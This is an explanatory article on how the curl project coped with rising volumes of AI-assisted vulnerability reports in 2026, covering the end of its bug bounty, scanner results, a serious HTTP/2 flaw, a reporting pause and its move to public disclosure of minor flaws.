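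The evidence that bounty money caused the rise in reports was weak. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that pay bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg published this comparison himself and admitted that he could not fully explain it. At FOSDEM, an audience member said that reports to their project, which had never had a bounty, had risen by 600%.

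Ending the rewards also risked driving away the few people who found most of the real flaws. By autumn 2024, five researchers had earned 44 of the 69 rewards, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, had earned 25. But Rogers, a successful bug hunter, thought curl should have ended the bounty long before. He argued that anyone able to find a critical flaw in curl would do it for the fame, and that $10,000 was not much to such a person. He also pointed out that a reward worth a lunch in Sweden can be a large sum in a poorer country. If he was right, the rewards did little to attract the best researchers but gave many others a reason to try their luck.

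The first results were mixed. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Eight days later, in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, he noted that the number of reports had fallen but that slop had already turned up on GitHub. GitHub was also a poor substitute for HackerOne, and within a week of the move he had listed 14 features he missed in *[Daniel's week] February 6, 2026*. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and in *curl security moves again* (2026) he called leaving a mistake.

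Stenberg says the slop stopped at the time of that return, a month after the bounty's last day. Ending the payments may have helped, but the number of reports then rose, which is hard to explain if money was people's main reason for sending them.

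## How do maintainers cope when AI reports describe real bugs?

curl's month on GitHub was quiet. In *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*, Stenberg counted eight vulnerability reports, one of them confirmed. New ones began to arrive as soon as HackerOne reopened, and these were mostly accurate. Reporters still used AI. By October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), it had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months. He does not call such reports slop, because they are typically correct, if far too long.

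### Six times as many vulnerabilities

Stenberg said that by 22 April the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to 15–16%, about the same as before the false reports of 2025. More of the unconfirmed reports also described ordinary bugs, but the total number of reports kept rising.

| Period | Vulnerability reports to curl |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 or 4 a week |
| Mid-April 2026 | one every 20 hours, or about 8 a week |
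| Late May 2026 | more than one a day |
| First week of August 2026, after a month's pause | 7 in the week |
| Late October 2026 | about 10 a day for several days |

With twice as many reports and three times the confirmed rate, curl has six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and document. At 3.5 reports a week and a confirmed rate of 5%, it would have had about one new vulnerability every six weeks. At 7 reports a week and 15%, it has about one a week.

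In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by June he expected more than 70. By 17 November the team had confirmed 81, or about 1.8 a week, according to Stenberg in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. The June release came with 18 CVEs, a record that lasted until October, when curl published 24.

Ordinary bugs add to the workload. For most of 2026, they made up about 43% of the vulnerability reports, so for each confirmed vulnerability there were nearly three other bugs to fix. In 2025, the team could close most reports without fixing anything.

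### What the reports do to a working day

In May, Stenberg described the strain in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). He normally works about 50 hours a week on curl, and was now spending almost all his days on security reports. He was handling every step himself, from checking the claim to writing the patch and the advisory. His wife expressed concern about his hours for the first time, and he worried about his teammates.

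He called the pressure mainly mental. Nobody forces the team to answer, but a growing list of possible security holes is hard to leave alone, and more reports arrive the next day. In his October slides, he put the work at hours to days per issue and noted that better reports take longer, although the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Several people also run the same tools on the same code, so the team receives detailed duplicates.

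In October, Stenberg set aside a Saturday to catch up, and about ten new reports a day arrived that weekend and in the days after it, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at 1.5 person-hours per report, the lowest estimate he gave in 2025, ten reports a day take 15 person-hours before anyone fixes anything. This rate was a peak, though. In the 25 days after curl announced that it would take minor reports in public, it received a little over 50 that way, about two a day.

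curl was not an isolated case. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon in April, people from more than twenty other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Wireshark, told him they had seen the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and projects with nothing to complain about had less reason to answer it.

### Forty-five findings in one email

The best evidence of how well AI judges its own findings comes from a batch of reports that curl asked for. OSS-Scanner is a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Curl maintainer Max Dymond signed the project up in late October, and on 5 November it received an automatic email listing 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one as MEDIUM and 44 as LOW. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet examined when Stenberg published the results for the 45 vulnerabilities in *curl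 on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

Each finding came with its own report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many included a suggested patch. Stenberg entered them in curl's public bug tracker over several days, to soften the effect on his colleagues. The team reached these verdicts:

| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
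| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

A maintainer who trusted the scanner's wrong finding and applied the recommended fix without checking it would have replaced curl's correct code with a version that contained the reported vulnerability.

Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing, which is an excellent result for any code analyser. The scanner was much worse at judging which bugs an attacker could exploit. It gave nearly everything the lowest severity, so it did not exaggerate wildly, but it classed too many ordinary bugs as minor vulnerabilities. Stenberg says human reporters also have trouble telling the two apart.

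curl had also moved that line. The project had begun to raise its requirements for LOW, and now dismissed more of the flaws that seemed too unlikely to matter. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might therefore have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg did not say how many, so the 11% is not directly comparable with the 15–16% of April.

Most of the bugs were theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them. On 18 November, eleven were still unfixed, and Stenberg was thinking of leaving the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

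### One serious flaw among many small ones

Other scans had given similar results. In May someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the team accepted one, rated LOW. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also gave very good descriptions of about twenty other bugs. In June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and produced 22 issues. The team confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

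Stenberg concluded in May that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. As he partly acknowledged, one scan of one project is thin evidence for so broad a claim. Earlier AI tools had also led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, so the easy bugs were already gone.

Aisle, whose staff had already sent curl lists of suspected problems in 2025, did far better. In about a year, its engineers and their AI tools found 35 vulnerabilities that received CVEs, more than any other group or person has found in curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the skilled people who backed up the tool's findings. Aisle's employees also wrote several dozen changes to curl. Stenberg does not say how many of Aisle's suspected problems the curl team rejected, so outsiders cannot compare Aisle's accuracy with the scanner's.

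Almost everything these tools found was minor. The exception was a flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic found with OSS-Scanner and reported on 15 September. It became CVE-2026-92392, curl's first vulnerability rated HIGH since October 2023.

The flaw is a use-after-free, the same kind of memory error as the one in FFmpeg's game-video decoder. It occurs when curl uploads data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a widely used version of the web's transfer protocol. When the server interrupts the upload in a particular way, curl releases a block of memory but keeps a pointer to it. While curl is shutting down, data from the server can end up in that block. curl treats part of the data as the address of code to run, which lets the attacker take control.

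A successful attack needs a lot of luck. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, curl has to reserve memory in exactly the right pattern, which differs from system to system, and the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with. A crash is much more likely than a successful attack, so the team rated the bug's severity HIGH rather than CRITICAL.

The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought release 8.23.0 forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That was 29 days after the report, which would just have met the 30-day deadline that Project Zero plans for 2028. To manage this, the team had to shorten its release cycle to six weeks, during which it also prepared 23 other CVEs and 55 patches for older versions of curl.

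In September, a scanner found curl's worst flaw in three years. In November, the same scanner sent 40 false alarms. Maintainers who leave the programme or skim its reports risk missing the next serious flaw, because someone has to read the trivial reports to find the important one.

### Why curl does not ignore the reports

People who object to AI often tell Stenberg to ignore whatever it produces. He answers that a vulnerability is just as dangerous if an AI found it, and that pretending otherwise would betray users.

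He has other reasons too. The project's reputation depends on its security record, even though curl's licence promises nothing and the team therefore has no legal duty to fix anything. Some of the maintainers also earn their living by selling support for curl to customers who came because of that reputation, and whose contracts include secure releases.

curl cannot simply refuse to issue CVEs either. The team discussed dismissing every LOW flaw, but the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl denies a number to a real vulnerability, Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, expects somebody else to assign one. The entry would then reach every company's security scanner without curl's own description of the problem.

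In November 2025 curl refused a CVE for an issue it did not consider a vulnerability, and the reporter's side appealed. The ruling came about seven months later, in June 2026, and supported curl. It was the project's first such dispute to reach a decision, and in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* Stenberg called the process "super weird and totally opaque". So curl can defend a well-founded refusal, but it would struggle to do so for dozens of flaws a year.

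### A month without reports

The curl team's boldest measure was to accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, a break that Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Paying customers kept their normal service, but anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August or buy a support contract.

Organisations that issue CVEs must answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, and curl was clearly reminded of this before the break. Stenberg replied that the body above curl in the CVE system could assign a number if it had to, but this was never needed.

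Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long time. Within days the maintainers felt relieved. They travelled, reviewed neglected contributions and wrote code for fun. Several other projects also paused.

The pause delayed curl's next release by two weeks, so finished fixes reached users later. It also left anyone who found a serious flaw in July with no private way to report it to the project. Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had gained from the break, but added that nobody knew yet.

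Curl's Daniel Stenberg had feared a flood of reports in August. At the rate of late May, finders would have been holding about 30 by then. Only seven came in the first week, and the team confirmed one, according to *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. Some finders may have lost interest, and others may have kept what they found. The maintainers welcomed the low number, but any unreported flaws could still be harmful, and other people could know about them.

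### Minor flaws in public

The October flood of reports led curl to make a more lasting change. Since 26 October it has asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM severity flaws in its public bug tracker, and it keeps only HIGH and CRITICAL ones private. Under this rule, more than 90% of the reports from recent years would have gone to the public tracker.

A maintainer first labels a report as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then marks the report as LOW, MEDIUM or no vulnerability, and will reconsider if someone objects with a good argument. It merges the fix as soon as it works. Outsiders can also help write the advisory and trace the bug's origin. Whenever curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, many researchers feed the fixes to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps. Stenberg also hopes they can do this before a release, so that curl can ship a better fix the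 first time.

He concedes that each report still takes as much work as before, and he can only hope that more people will share the work. There was little sign of that in the first weeks, when curl's own maintainers worked through all 45 of the scanner's findings.

Attackers can also read the tracker. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the discussion is public from the first day, but curl sends the CVE to the central database only when it releases the fix, perhaps several weeks later. Most companies' security tools receive information about the flaw at that point, so an attacker who watches the tracker has a head start over a company that relies on a scanner.

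The new policy probably adds only modest risk. Fixes for minor flaws were already public before a release, so the main change is that these flaws become public days earlier, when they are reported instead of when they are fixed. Someone could also post a HIGH-severity flaw publicly by mistake, but Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem.

Nick Wellnhofer went further at libxml2, a library for reading XML files. He was an unpaid maintainer spending hours every week on security reports, and in 2025 he stopped keeping them secret. He would treat a vulnerability like any other bug, disclosing it immediately and fixing it when he had time. This saves a volunteer more work than curl's rule does, but it leaves users unprotected until a serious flaw is fixed. Wellnhofer later stepped down anyway.

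### A higher bar and a shorter queue

curl also saves work by raising the threshold for a LOW severity rating. AI models try huge numbers of combinations of libcurl's options, and many of the flaws they report need a sequence of calls that no real program would make. Others would cause a failure every time, so a developer would notice at once. curl still fixes these bugs, but it no longer issues an advisory and a CVE for each.

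This spares people downstream as well. In the late summer of 2026, a large US power infrastructure company asked Stenberg to update a copy of libcurl that its vulnerability scanner had flagged on a Windows machine. He could not help, because another program had installed the file and only that program's makers could safely replace it. Every CVE for a flaw that will never hurt anyone can set off more searches like this. But the team will sometimes misjudge a flaw, and users will then have no warning that they need the update.

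curl also limits how much help it accepts at once. Contributions made partly with AI rose steeply in the autumn, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes they were submitting. Each person may now have only two proposed changes open at a time, with or without AI. The limit protects the reviewers, but it also slows down a skilled contributor with five good fixes. And curl now asks reporters to explain problems briefly in their own voice and not to paste in long AI-written explanations.

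### Patches and money

Reporters could take over some of the work by contributing fixes, but Stenberg complained in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* that very few of them ever did. AI makes it easier to attach a patch to a report, but many of these patches need more work. Some of the patches that came with the OSS-Scanner findings were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix.

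Bug bounties are also under pressure. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, had paused its payouts by April. Google paused its own bounty for open-source software in October because of the number of AI submissions.

Stenberg would most like companies that build curl into their products to pay for support, so that the project could employ more developers. He argues that checking findings costs far more than producing them. His slides cite an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much, not including any fixes. Contrast sells security products and has an interest in such figures, but curl's experience also suggests that checking is the more expensive part.

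Little of this money has arrived. Two companies, Automattic and CodeRabbit, recently became sponsors at $1,000 a month each, far less in total than a developer's salary. The July pause gave worried companies an obvious reason to buy a support contract, but none did. Stenberg took this to mean that they were not worried. They may also have assumed, correctly, that curl would fix everything for free in August. Stenberg has admitted to some jealousy of projects that shipped a disastrous bug, because several of them got funding and full-time staff afterwards.

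### How long the wave might last

Extra staff would matter less if the reports were about to run out. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, argued in a comment on Stenberg's blog that projects are clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and will have fewer urgent releases once it is gone.

curl's figures partly support this. One of the vulnerabilities published in June had been in the code since March 2001, and the median age of curl's vulnerabilities was over six years. Stenberg expects newly reported flaws to become much younger as the backlog runs out. In June he had not seen that happen, and he could not say whether the end was six months or four years away. Meanwhile curl's developers make about 11 changes a day, and some of those contain new bugs.
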